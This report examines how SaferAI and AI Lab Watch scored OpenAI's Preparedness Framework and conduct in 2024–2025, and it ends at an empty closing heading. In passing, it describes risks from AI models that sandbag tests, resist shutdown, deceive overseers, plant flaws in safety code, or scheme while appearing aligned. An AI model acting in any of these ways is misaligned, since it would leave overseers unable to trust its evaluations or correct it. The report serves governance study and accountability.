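# How SaferAI and AI Lab Watch rated OpenAI's risk management, 2024–2025

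## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the two outside raters

A safety framework is an AI company's policy for handling the most severe risks from its models. It sets out which dangerous abilities the company will test for, which results would be alarming, and what protections must then be in place before the company releases the model or keeps building it. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks.

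These promises were voluntary, and OpenAI checks its own compliance with them. It writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether a model has crossed one. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can act without the group. The board can reverse that decision. OpenAI can also rewrite the whole policy, as it did in April 2025. Close outside review is therefore clearly useful for judging whether the promises are good enough and whether OpenAI keeps them.

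Neither of the two raters, SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, has any official standing. SaferAI is a French nonprofit, founded by Siméon Campos, that works on how AI companies measure and manage risk. It grades what companies have put in writing, so a change of wording can change a score even if the company's behavior stays the same. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, runs the website AI Lab Watch, where he scores companies on publicly available information about their conduct.

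### The Beta of December 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or severely harm or kill many people. It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources or do AI research without people.

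Each category had four risk levels, low, medium, high and critical, with a written definition for each. Take weapons. A model at low was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. At medium it gave real help to people who were already experts. At high it could enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat, and at critical it could do so for anyone at all. (The high and critical levels also had other routes in, such as helping an expert to invent a new threat.)

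OpenAI planned to score a model twice in every category, once before mitigations and once after. Mitigations are measures such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or limiting who can use it. The score before mitigations determined how tightly the company had to guard the model against theft. OpenAI could deploy a model only if its score after mitigations was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below. In one of the document's worked examples, a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. OpenAI holds back the release, adds mitigations, tests again, and goes ahead once the score has fallen to medium.

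The tests were to run before, during and after training, including whenever "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled. To approximate the worst known case, OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse, with no mitigations in place.

Two other provisions covered what the tests might miss. OpenAI acknowledged that its list of risks was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and gave its Preparedness team the ongoing job of looking for "unknown unknowns" and arguing for new categories as they emerged. The Safety Advisory Group was to call for safety drills at least once a year so that staff could rehearse for a fast-moving emergency and see how the company would hold up under the pressures of its own business and culture.

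### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), version 2, is dated 15 April 2025 and opens with four reasons for the rewrite. First, and most important, OpenAI wrote that its models had so far been safe to deploy without safeguards because they were not capable enough to pose severe risks, but that this would soon change. Measuring capabilities would no longer be enough, and the company had to design safeguards it could rely on. Second, it was releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep pace. Third, more companies were building frontier models, which OpenAI thought made it more important to share its thinking. Fourth, it had another year of experience to draw on.

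The new version starts with five tests for deciding which risks to track. A risk must be plausible, with an identifiable path from the model to the harm, and it must be measurable. It must be severe, which OpenAI now defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same outcome with the tools of, say, 2021. And the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

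The revised framework has three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement was part of the old autonomy category, which OpenAI split up. OpenAI removed nuclear and radiological threats from the tracked categories, arguing that nobody can fully study them outside a classified setting.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely, a change that Goldman and Kahn (2025) put in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI argued that many of the problems with persuasion need society-wide solutions, and that persuasion did not meet the new criteria. It said it would instead address the subject through its Model Spec (the published rules for how its models should behave), a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework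 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cited the Beta's definition of critical persuasion, a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest, and argued that no response by society could deal with such a model.

He has a point, because the Beta's rationale for that level was that such a model would be a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that persuasion falls short of severe harm. OpenAI's argument is much stronger for the medium level, where the worry was scams and slanted journalism. The subject came back a year later in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that the company wrote to meet Californian and European law. The *Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" among its risks but sets no tiers for it, and OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

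Below the tracked categories OpenAI added five research categories, for risks that it wants to study but cannot yet measure well or that matter mainly because they would weaken other protections:

- long-range autonomy, or carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction
- sandbagging, where a model behaves differently under test than it does in real use, so that the test misleads
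- autonomous replication and adaptation, where a model survives, copies itself and resists shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving its overseers or planting flaws in safety code
- nuclear and radiological capabilities

Some of these commit OpenAI to a specific response. If a model is sandbagging, OpenAI says it will find a way to test around this or else assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities. Others mostly commit the company to more research.

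### Levels, reports and safeguards

OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, saying they played no operational part in its work. This is a little odd, since medium was the cutoff for release. The main change was that OpenAI dropped the second score, which came from re-running capability tests on a model with its safeguards on. In the change log at the end of version 2, OpenAI calls this a "flawed approach." A model with High capability must now have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before deployment, and a model with Critical capability must also have them during development. High now means that a model significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

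The reasoning is sound enough, because a model that refuses a test question still has the ability to answer it, and somebody may find a way around the refusal. But the Beta defined a level that a model had to come down to, while Version 2 relies on the Safety Advisory Group, and then the company's leadership, to judge that the risk is small enough.

The thresholds also changed. In biology and chemistry they became harder to reach, because version 2 dropped the Beta's rule that a model was Critical if it enabled anyone to create a known threat. In cybersecurity the top threshold became easier to reach, because a model now needs to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" rather than in "all software projects". OpenAI applied the new wording to a forthcoming model, Astra, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and concluded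 that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI had written in version 2 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level, but it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, with the April 2025 framework still in place.

OpenAI now presents its evidence in two kinds of report. A Capabilities Report, which replaces the Beta's scorecard, collects test results for the Safety Advisory Group, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could come about, matches each to the protections against it, and gives evidence of how well those protections work and how much risk remains. It must cover harm from malicious users and from a misaligned model, meaning one that acts against its developers' intentions. For High cyber capability, OpenAI requires protection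 against misalignment even when it uses the model only internally, if that use is large-scale. The Beta had one sentence on whether a model was sufficiently aligned. Stein-Perlman wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was clearly better but underspecified, especially on misalignment.

### The marginal risk clause

Version 2 also has a provision about OpenAI's competitors. Suppose another company releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The danger is then out in the world already, and OpenAI's own precautions can do less to reduce it. In that case OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out four conditions:

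1. OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risk landscape has actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It still keeps its safeguards at a more protective level than the other developer's.

In the framework itself, OpenAI adds to the fourth condition that it will share information to support the claim. It says the aim is to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

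The fourth condition requires only that OpenAI's safeguards be more protective than the rival's, so if the rival has none, almost any safeguards would meet it. Protection therefore depends mostly on the third condition, which OpenAI assesses for itself and for which it gives no measure. Outsiders could most easily check the condition of public acknowledgement. Rivals' behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions in a less conspicuous way. Whenever the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", and OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to that step.

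### Steven Adler's objection

When version 2 came out, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained on X that the company was quietly reducing its commitments. He wrote that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and had left this off its list of changes.

The two texts largely support his claim. In the Beta, OpenAI said it would test versions fine-tuned for particular kinds of misuse. Version 2's passage on testing methods mentions fine-tuning only as an example of what the company might do "if the weights will be released", meaning anyone could download the model and retrain it. The relevant change log entry refers to "more detail" on how OpenAI draws out a model's abilities and does not mention any such reduction.

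Adler's complaint needs qualifying, because OpenAI still commits to testing a version of the model that hardly ever refuses on safety grounds, and notes that this may take a separate variant. It may also have to test again if it starts letting customers fine-tune a model. So it gave up only the promise to train a model towards a specific misuse and see how dangerous it becomes. That is still a loss, because a model that merely stops refusing may be less capable in, say, virology than one trained for the purpose.

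The change log has other omissions too. It records that OpenAI would "deprioritize" safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which testers attack the company's safeguards. But it omits the end of the standing search for unknown unknowns and of the rule about testing whenever effective compute more than doubles. In the Beta, OpenAI also promised that independent third parties would audit the test results. In Version 2, it offers outside evaluation if it thinks a deployment warrants it and "when available and feasible", and the change log omits that change as well. OpenAI introduced the list as "key changes" and never called it complete, but a reader who relied on it would have missed several places where the commitments, which SaferAI grades, got weaker.

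### Timeline

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the Beta |
| April 2024 | Stein-Perlman launches AI Lab Watch with its first scores |
| October 2024 | SaferAI publishes its first ratings |
| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI publishes version 2 |
| Later in 2025 | SaferAI publishes its second edition, and Stein-Perlman updates his scores |
| 28 May 2026 | OpenAI publishes the Frontier Governance Framework alongside version 2 |
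| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI says it is rewriting the Preparedness Framework |

Version 2 remains in force in late 2026. OpenAI has announced a rewrite, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), but OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still uses version 2's three tracked categories and its High and Critical levels.

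## SaferAI's scores for OpenAI's written commitments

SaferAI was fairly positive about the Preparedness Framework at first. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an undated memo that SaferAI sent to OpenAI for feedback, listed ways in which the Beta version of the framework improved on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The first was how often the companies would test. OpenAI planned to run its safety tests whenever effective compute doubled, and Anthropic whenever it quadrupled. SaferAI pointed out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous capability might therefore emerge over a threefold increase or less, and a company that tested at every quadrupling could miss it for a while. SaferAI considered OpenAI's plan wiser, "if they're able to stick to it".

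The memo also praised the safety drills, the board's power to overturn the chief executive's decisions, and the search for unknown unknowns (dangers that tests for known risks usually miss).

SaferAI then made ten suggestions. The most ambitious was that OpenAI should translate its capability levels into risks, meaning the likelihood and severity of actual damage. For example, if a model reached the high level for weapons, OpenAI would estimate how likely it was that an employee would leak it and a terrorist would use it to kill 1% of the population, even if the best estimate it could manage was a range like 0.1% to 1%. SaferAI also wanted some people from outside the company on the Safety Advisory Group, and it thought many of the high and critical thresholds were much too high. It said it was unacceptable for OpenAI to train a model that could help an undergraduate make a bioweapon while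 the company's security stayed at its current level.

### The ratings of 2024 and 2025

In its first ratings, published in October 2024, SaferAI graded six companies from 0 to 5 on their red-teaming and their strategies for modelling threats and reducing risk. Chow (2024) reported in *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* that SaferAI rated OpenAI "weak". He did not give OpenAI's score, but it must have been below 2.2, because Anthropic had the highest score of the six with 2.2.

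SaferAI published the second edition of its ratings in July 2025, three months after version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework came out. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described SaferAI's new scale of 0 to 100% and new list of 65 criteria. OpenAI scored 33%.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues explain how SaferAI reaches a score such as 33%. They assessed only each company's safety framework, not its other publications. Their criteria come from an earlier paper by Campos and colleagues, which adapted risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They call these criteria an aspirational benchmark, so 33% partly reflects how young the field is. The March 2026 version of their paper gives the detailed scores.

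The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification** covers known risks, the search for unknown ones, and risk modelling, which means working out step by step how a risk could lead to harm.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation** covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds it uses to stay within that limit.
- **Risk treatment** covers security, safeguards against misuse, protection against misaligned models, and continued testing of all these.
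- **Risk governance** covers who decides, who can object, who checks and what the public learns.

A company can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 10% means the company barely acknowledges the matter, and 50% means it gives decent information but leaves important gaps. Vague wording lowers the score, so "we may consider" earns less than "we will". The researchers weighted the criteria by how important they considered each one. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance, and two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

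Much of the second dimension depends on two kinds of indicator. A risk indicator is a measurable sign of how dangerous a model is, usually its score on a capability test. A control indicator is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attempts to bypass them that succeed. SaferAI wants companies to set a rule that if a model crosses a given threshold on the risk indicator, its safeguards must meet a given threshold on the control indicator. The company should also explain why the danger would then stay within its risk tolerance. If the safeguards fall short, it should stop developing or deploying the model until they improve.

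### How OpenAI got 33%

In the main results, OpenAI has 32% for risk identification, 28% for risk analysis, 38% for risk treatment and 35% for governance. Since the four count equally:

(32 + 28 + 38 + 35) / 4 = 33.25

The paper's appendix gives different figures for two of these scores. It lists governance at 39%, which the researchers also use in their discussion of the results, and risk analysis at 25%. The governance change alone would raise OpenAI's total to 34.25%, equal to Anthropic's. With both changes, the total is 33.5%, close to the headline figure.

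The gap in risk analysis between the main text and the appendix seems to come from a single criterion. OpenAI's commitment to halt development when safeguards are inadequate scores 50% in the main text and 25% in the appendix. With the published weights, that difference accounts for the whole gap of about three points. In governance, OpenAI's use of external auditors scores 50% in the main text and 75% in the appendix, which explains two and a half of the four points. The appendix may be mostly an older set of marks, since its totals for Anthropic and Meta match the ones SaferAI announced in July 2025. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture.

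The third column below shows how much a perfect mark on each criterion would add to OpenAI's total, and the last column shows how much OpenAI's actual mark adds. Both are calculated from the weights in the appendix.

| Criterion | OpenAI's mark | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering the known risks | 75% | 5 | 3.75 |
| Justifying which risks it leaves out | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
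| Searching for unknown risks | 0% | 5 | 0 |
| Board committee overseeing risk | 90% | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Internal audit | 0% | 2.5 | 0 |
| Eliciting a model's full capabilities | 90% | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Evaluation frequency | 0% | 1.25 | 0 |
| Written thresholds for security | 10% | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| Committee advising management on risk | 90% | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 0.83 | 0 |

Almost a fifth of OpenAI's total comes from the first two rows. Stelling and colleagues credit the company with breaking loss of control over AI into parts, such as sandbagging and autonomous replication. In the main text they mistakenly call these "tracked subcategories". They are only research categories in version 2, so the 75% looks a bit generous.

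### The high marks

Eliciting capabilities means getting a model to do its best on a dangerous task, so that the company doesn't underestimate what an attacker could get out of it. OpenAI scored 90%, the highest mark of any company. The criterion is not very sensitive to the change behind Steven Adler's complaint about fine-tuned models, because SaferAI accepts tests on either a fine-tuned model or one that does not refuse, and OpenAI still promises the latter.

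SaferAI gave OpenAI 90% for having a committee that advises management on risk, the Safety Advisory Group. It gave OpenAI 50% on whether anyone can challenge management's decisions, because OpenAI's leaders can act without the group. The 90% is fair for the group's written role, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the group has more power than it does.

The third 90% score was for the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports from OpenAI's leaders. This score counts three times as much toward the total as the advisory group's.

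OpenAI also scored well, at 75%, for naming three aims for its safeguards against misuse: resisting attempts to get around the safeguards, detecting harmful use, and limiting some capabilities to trusted users. It scored 10% for quantifying these aims, and no company scored higher.

### The low marks

OpenAI got zero for evaluation frequency because version 2 has no fixed schedule for repeating the tests. For full marks, a company has to test both at regular intervals and after set increases in computing power, and explain why it chose those intervals and increases.

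OpenAI also got zero for internal audit, a unit inside the company that independently checks whether the controls work. It has no executive risk officer, who would make sure the risk process runs properly but not be the one taking the risks. Banks have long had both, so OpenAI could presumably add them without any new science.

OpenAI's security commitments are more mixed. It describes in some detail the measures it requires for a model with High capability, but not for one with Critical capability. It also doesn't define how much security is enough, for example by naming the kind of attacker that should be unable to steal the model, so SaferAI gave it only 10% for its security thresholds. SaferAI had proposed standards of this kind in its memo on the Beta, with "Google-level" security for medium-level models and "military-level" security for high-level ones.

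OpenAI has not done much better on the memo's main suggestion, about likelihood and severity. It defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, which earned it 50% for describing its risk tolerance in words. But it has never said what probability of such harm it would accept, so it got 10% for a partly numerical tolerance and zero for a fully numerical one. Its most precise threshold is for AI self-improvement. One trigger is AI speeding up research so much that a generation of progress takes a fifth as long as in 2024, sustained for several months. Even with that example, OpenAI got only 25% for putting numbers on its risk indicators.

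### What the April 2025 revision did to the score

Stelling and colleagues say three changes since the Beta lowered OpenAI's score: OpenAI removed the emphasis on finding unknown unknowns, removed safety drills, and added the marginal risk clause. They don't quantify the effect, but the weights allow a rough estimate.

Take the search for unknown risks. It makes up 20% of risk identification, which is a quarter of the total, and 70% of it is for a search inside the company, as the Beta promised. Full marks also require details of the staff, time and access to the model that the searchers would have, so suppose that the old promise would have earned 50%:

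0.25 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 50 = 1.75

OpenAI's total would then have been 35%. With full marks for the internal search, the gain would have been 3.5 points.

Safety drills affect the score much less. SaferAI counts them under risk culture, a criterion worth 0.83 points on which OpenAI already has 10%, so bringing them back could add at most 0.75 points. The marginal risk clause affects the criterion on whether a company shows that its safeguards keep risk below its tolerance. SaferAI says this judgement should not depend on what other companies tolerate. The criterion is worth 3.25 points, and OpenAI got 25%. Matching the best mark of any company, 50%, would have added about 0.8 points. So the three changes together probably lowered OpenAI's score by around three points.

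Test frequency is surprisingly missing from the list, given that it was the first thing SaferAI praised in the Beta and version 2 got zero for it. Version 2 got zero because OpenAI had dropped the rule about doubling compute, not because SaferAI had changed its mind about frequent testing. The old rule would surely have earned some marks, though not full marks, since it set no regular interval. This is probably the clearest case of a commitment getting weaker between SaferAI's early view and its later one, but it could change the total by at most 1.25 points.

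The revision also added things that SaferAI rewards. OpenAI's five tests for deciding which risks to track help to explain its 50% for justifying exclusions, which added 2.5 points to its overall score. Its new material on misaligned models earned 50% on two other criteria, which together added about 1.5 points. The Beta would have earned only some of these points, so the gains may have offset much of the loss. It's hard to tell from these figures whether the revision raised or lowered OpenAI's overall score. SaferAI could settle this by scoring the Beta against its 65 criteria, but it does not appear to have published such a score.

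### Why the 2024 and 2025 ratings cannot be compared

SaferAI's 2024 and 2025 ratings aren't directly comparable, because SaferAI changed the scale, the criteria and the documents it read. In 2024 it looked at everything a company had made public, including system cards and research papers, while in 2025 it read only the safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2024 rating of 2.2 out of 5 converts to 44%, but the gap between that and its later 34% isn't reliable evidence of a steep fall.

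Stelling and colleagues had good reasons for the switch. A framework is a lasting commitment, while a system card may describe something a company did only once. Some companies also publish far more than others, which could have favoured large companies in the first ratings. OpenAI is a large company, so the switch may well have lowered its score even if its policies stayed the same. The switch could also have raised its score, if the new criteria happened to suit version 2.

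The researchers say they now keep their method fixed so that others can follow a company's progress. That should make later editions easier to compare, although small differences will still mean little. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a July 2025 scoring sheet by an American nonprofit, has almost the same criteria and weights as SaferAI's. The two lists are too similar not to have a common origin, although the sheet doesn't name SaferAI. It gives OpenAI 27% for risk identification, compared with 32% in SaferAI's paper. For risk analysis, Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) gives OpenAI 34%, compared with 28% in the paper.

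Scores on individual criteria changed much more. For having and publishing risk models, OpenAI got 75% on the institute's sheet and 25% from SaferAI. OpenAI had not replaced version 2 between the two gradings, so the difference most likely comes from the graders. The changes in the two dimensions happen to offset each other almost completely, so the total seems more reliable than the scores that make it up.

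### The limits of grading commitments

Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%, so they publish their reasoning for every mark, with quotations from the frameworks.

More seriously, SaferAI's scores measure whether a commitment exists and how fully the company describes it, not whether it is any good. A company can define its thresholds clearly and score well even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI had made this same criticism of the Beta's thresholds, but its later method does not take it into account. When OpenAI made its top threshold in biology harder to reach in version 2, the change did not in itself lower its score.

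The scores also don't measure whether a company keeps its word. OpenAI may do more than it publicly promises, in which case 33% is too low, or it may do less. The paper's example of a broken promise is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on the model and its testing) after committing to share its test results. Companies also have some reason to promise less. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and the researchers acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability. They still think companies should make such commitments, because the purpose of a framework is accountability. But they write that without independent audits, outsiders can't distinguish a company with good practices and a thin document from one that has a good document but doesn't follow it well.

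## AI Lab Watch's scores for OpenAI's conduct

With AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman tried to score what AI companies were doing to make an extreme catastrophe less likely. He listed actions they could take, sorted them into categories, and used public information to give each company a percentage in each category. In *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, Stein-Perlman (2024) described the project as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me".

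Each category's weight depends on how much it currently matters for safety and how much he can learn about it from his criteria, so an important subject may count for little if outsiders can't see much of it. On AI Lab Watch's homepage, he calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and says he endorses "the words more than the numbers".

He announced a second version of the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* and said he mostly saw it as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it had so many numbers in that case, he replied that they were much better than nothing and that he knew of no better design. Another reader asked what a score of 37% meant. Presumably a company would score 100% if it did everything on the list, so the score measures the share of one person's criteria that a company meets, not its chance of avoiding disaster.

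### The first scorecard

The launch post doesn't give OpenAI's total on the 2024 scorecard, and the later site replaced that scorecard with a new one. A reader commenting on *Introducing AI Lab Watch* said the site rated OpenAI and Anthropic the "least-bad" companies, so OpenAI was presumably near the top.

The missing number would be of limited use for comparing the two versions, because Stein-Perlman redid the content from scratch for the second. The 2024 categories included deployment, training, internal governance and the company's alignment program, none of which is a category in the 2025 version. Any difference between the two totals could come entirely from the change in categories.

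Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thought the first version focused far too much on rogue AI and gave too little weight to biological threats. He also asked why companies got no points for a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee. (SaferAI later gave OpenAI zero for lacking much the same things.)

According to Hendrycks, about a fifth of the governance points were for not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop former employees from criticising the company. Within weeks, news broke that OpenAI had threatened to take away departing employees' equity unless they signed one. OpenAI then released former employees from these agreements, except where the agreement was mutual. The episode was revealing about OpenAI's conduct, but it has no obvious place in the 2025 categories.

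### OpenAI's 17%

On 13 July 2025, OpenAI had a total of 17%. The last column multiplies each mark by its weight.

| Category | Weight | OpenAI's mark | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 32% | 8.64 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 37% | 5.18 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 0% | 0 |
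| Sharing risk information | 8% | 32% | 2.56 |
| Planning | 6% | 0% | 0 |
| **Total** | 100% | | **17.40** |

The table on the site also has an asterisk beside OpenAI's name, but does not explain it.

OpenAI earned nearly all of its points in risk assessment, safety research and sharing information, which together have slightly less than half the weight. It earned only one point in the other four categories, which mostly concern preparation for models much more capable than those of mid-2025.

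Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025. His final scores for OpenAI were 34% for risk assessment, 3% for scheming, 35% for safety research, 9% for misuse and still 0% for security. With July's weights and July's scores for the other two categories, the total would be about 18%. The July and final scores are much easier to compare than those of 2024 and 2025, but both date from after OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, so comparing them can't show the rewrite's effect.

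### Testing for dangerous capabilities

For risk assessment, Stein-Perlman wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities and to run uplift experiments, which measure how much better people do at a dangerous task with the model's help. Stein-Perlman also wants companies to prepare to check whether their models will behave well when the stakes are high.

His other writing suggests why OpenAI got only about a third of the marks. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) complained that companies published test results without explaining why those results showed that a model was safe. For example, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would have put them at the High level. It reported four biology tests of its model o3. On the first, o3 did so well that the test was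 becoming too easy to be useful, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below the High threshold, and did not say what result would have changed its mind.

OpenAI's cybersecurity reasoning had the same gap. The company said its models did not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges to be dangerous. But Deep Research, its research agent, solved 70% of them without internet access, and OpenAI never said what score would be worrying.

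OpenAI may have had a good answer. One commenter on the post argued that tests need to be very hard because they don't require the long memory or continuous learning that real work does. A model could therefore beat experts on a set of questions and still be a poor guide through months of laboratory work. But Stein-Perlman was complaining that OpenAI hadn't explained its reasoning, which would have taken very little effort.

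He also thought the tests underestimated what the models could do. On AI research tasks, OpenAI gave its models a single attempt, but real users can try several times and keep the best result. When Google DeepMind rescored a similar test of its own to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72.

A company can test the finished model before release, or test an earlier version and leave enough of a safety buffer that a somewhat better final model would still be safe. In the Beta, OpenAI had chosen to test the finished model. In *Zach Stein-Perlman's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts, Stein-Perlman wrote that this was going badly. OpenAI rushed the tests of GPT-4o to avoid delaying the launch. It then tested a weak early version of o1, which did worse on some tasks than the already released o1-preview. He thought testing an early version could be fine if OpenAI left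 a buffer, but it didn't seem to have one.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given testers less than a week to check a major new model. OpenAI denied compromising on safety, as TechCrunch noted in *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*. The forecaster Peter Wildeford objected to Stein-Perlman that OpenAI had announced o3 in December 2024, invited outside safety testers then, and still hadn't released it about four months later. Stein-Perlman admitted that he couldn't explain the delay, but he doubted that safety testing was the reason, since OpenAI had done so little of it for other models.

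A deeper problem is that this category, which has the largest weight and supplies half of OpenAI's 17%, covers work that may change little of what the company does. In the discussion under *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a reader asked "So what?" and Stein-Perlman replied that he didn't know. He did not expect test results to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions.

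### Preparing for more capable models

The scheming category covers models that pretend to be aligned while working against safety measures. If a company can't reliably prevent scheming, Stein-Perlman wants it to be able to catch some scheming models and to use possibly scheming models safely, especially internally.

OpenAI's 2% fits his criticism of version 2 of the framework. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, he objected that OpenAI seemed willing to accept good behaviour in tests, or even by earlier models, as enough evidence of alignment. But a scheming model could do something catastrophic so rarely that it never happened during testing. OpenAI listed several kinds of evidence without saying which it would require or how strong the evidence had to be. Only cyber capability clearly triggered these protections, though he tentatively wanted AI self-improvement to trigger them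 too.

Misuse prevention means being ready to stop catastrophic misuse of models that customers access through OpenAI's servers. He found the kinds of safeguards in version 2 reasonable but again couldn't tell how well they had to work. The score's later rise from 5% to 9% may reflect new safeguards. According to *AI Lab Watch*, Reletter's directory page for his newsletter, he wrote in August 2025 that companies had defended their models as lacking dangerous capabilities until about three months earlier, but had since begun to rely on safeguards.

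AI Lab Watch gave OpenAI a zero for security against a very demanding standard. Stein-Perlman thinks that by the time AI massively speeds up research, companies should be able to protect their models from top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers, in effect the leading state agencies. OpenAI's security appendix consists largely of general principles, such as using multi-factor authentication and limiting staff to the access they need. Stein-Perlman wanted outside audits that the public could see, or at least statements that competent attackers had tried a particular attack and failed.

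OpenAI's actual security could be better than its 0% score suggests. When a reader of the first scorecard argued that Google protected its systems better than OpenAI or Anthropic, Stein-Perlman agreed, but said this was hard to capture with objective criteria and public information. OpenAI had still shown no public sign of preparing for attackers of this kind.

OpenAI also scores zero for planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and making AI safe turns out to be hard. Its highest score, 37%, is for boosting safety research. Companies earn credit in this category for publishing research on extreme risks, mentoring outside researchers and giving them deep access to models, which can include permission to fine-tune a model or use a version that doesn't refuse requests.

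One of OpenAI's best-known promises in this area shows how hard such promises are to score. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over the next four years. A reader complained that the first scorecard gave no credit for this "hard commitment". Stein-Perlman later wrote that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the promise by denying computing power to Superalignment, the team working on the problem. He accepted that, read literally, the promise might not require OpenAI to provide any computing power until 2027.

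### GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the missing reports

The category for sharing risk information covers incidents, risks and capabilities. In its Beta Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had promised to publish its risk scorecard. When it released GPT-4o in May 2024, it said only that the model was no higher than medium in any category, and Stein-Perlman complained about this repeatedly. OpenAI kept the promise in August, about three months late, by publishing a system card with the scorecard and test results. Stein-Perlman congratulated the company, though he found the details a bit thin.

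On 14 April 2025, the day before it published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). A month later, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was no more intelligent than o3 and introduced no new ways of interacting with it. OpenAI also launched a web page for its safety test results and promised to publish them more often.

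The defence is reasonable with regard to danger, because if o3 is below the High threshold, a weaker model probably is too. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project disagreed, telling TechCrunch that GPT-4.1's performance gains made a report even more important. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that system cards are voluntary, so each company decides when to publish one. But before the 2023 AI summit in Britain, OpenAI had called them "a key part" of its approach to accountability.

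Version 2 of the framework would not have settled the matter, because OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments" and decides which deployments are major. The release could not affect OpenAI's score from SaferAI, which read only the frameworks. It could have affected the AI Lab Watch score, but only slightly, since even a zero for sharing information would have lowered OpenAI's total by only 2.6 points.

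### What Stein-Perlman thought of the two frameworks

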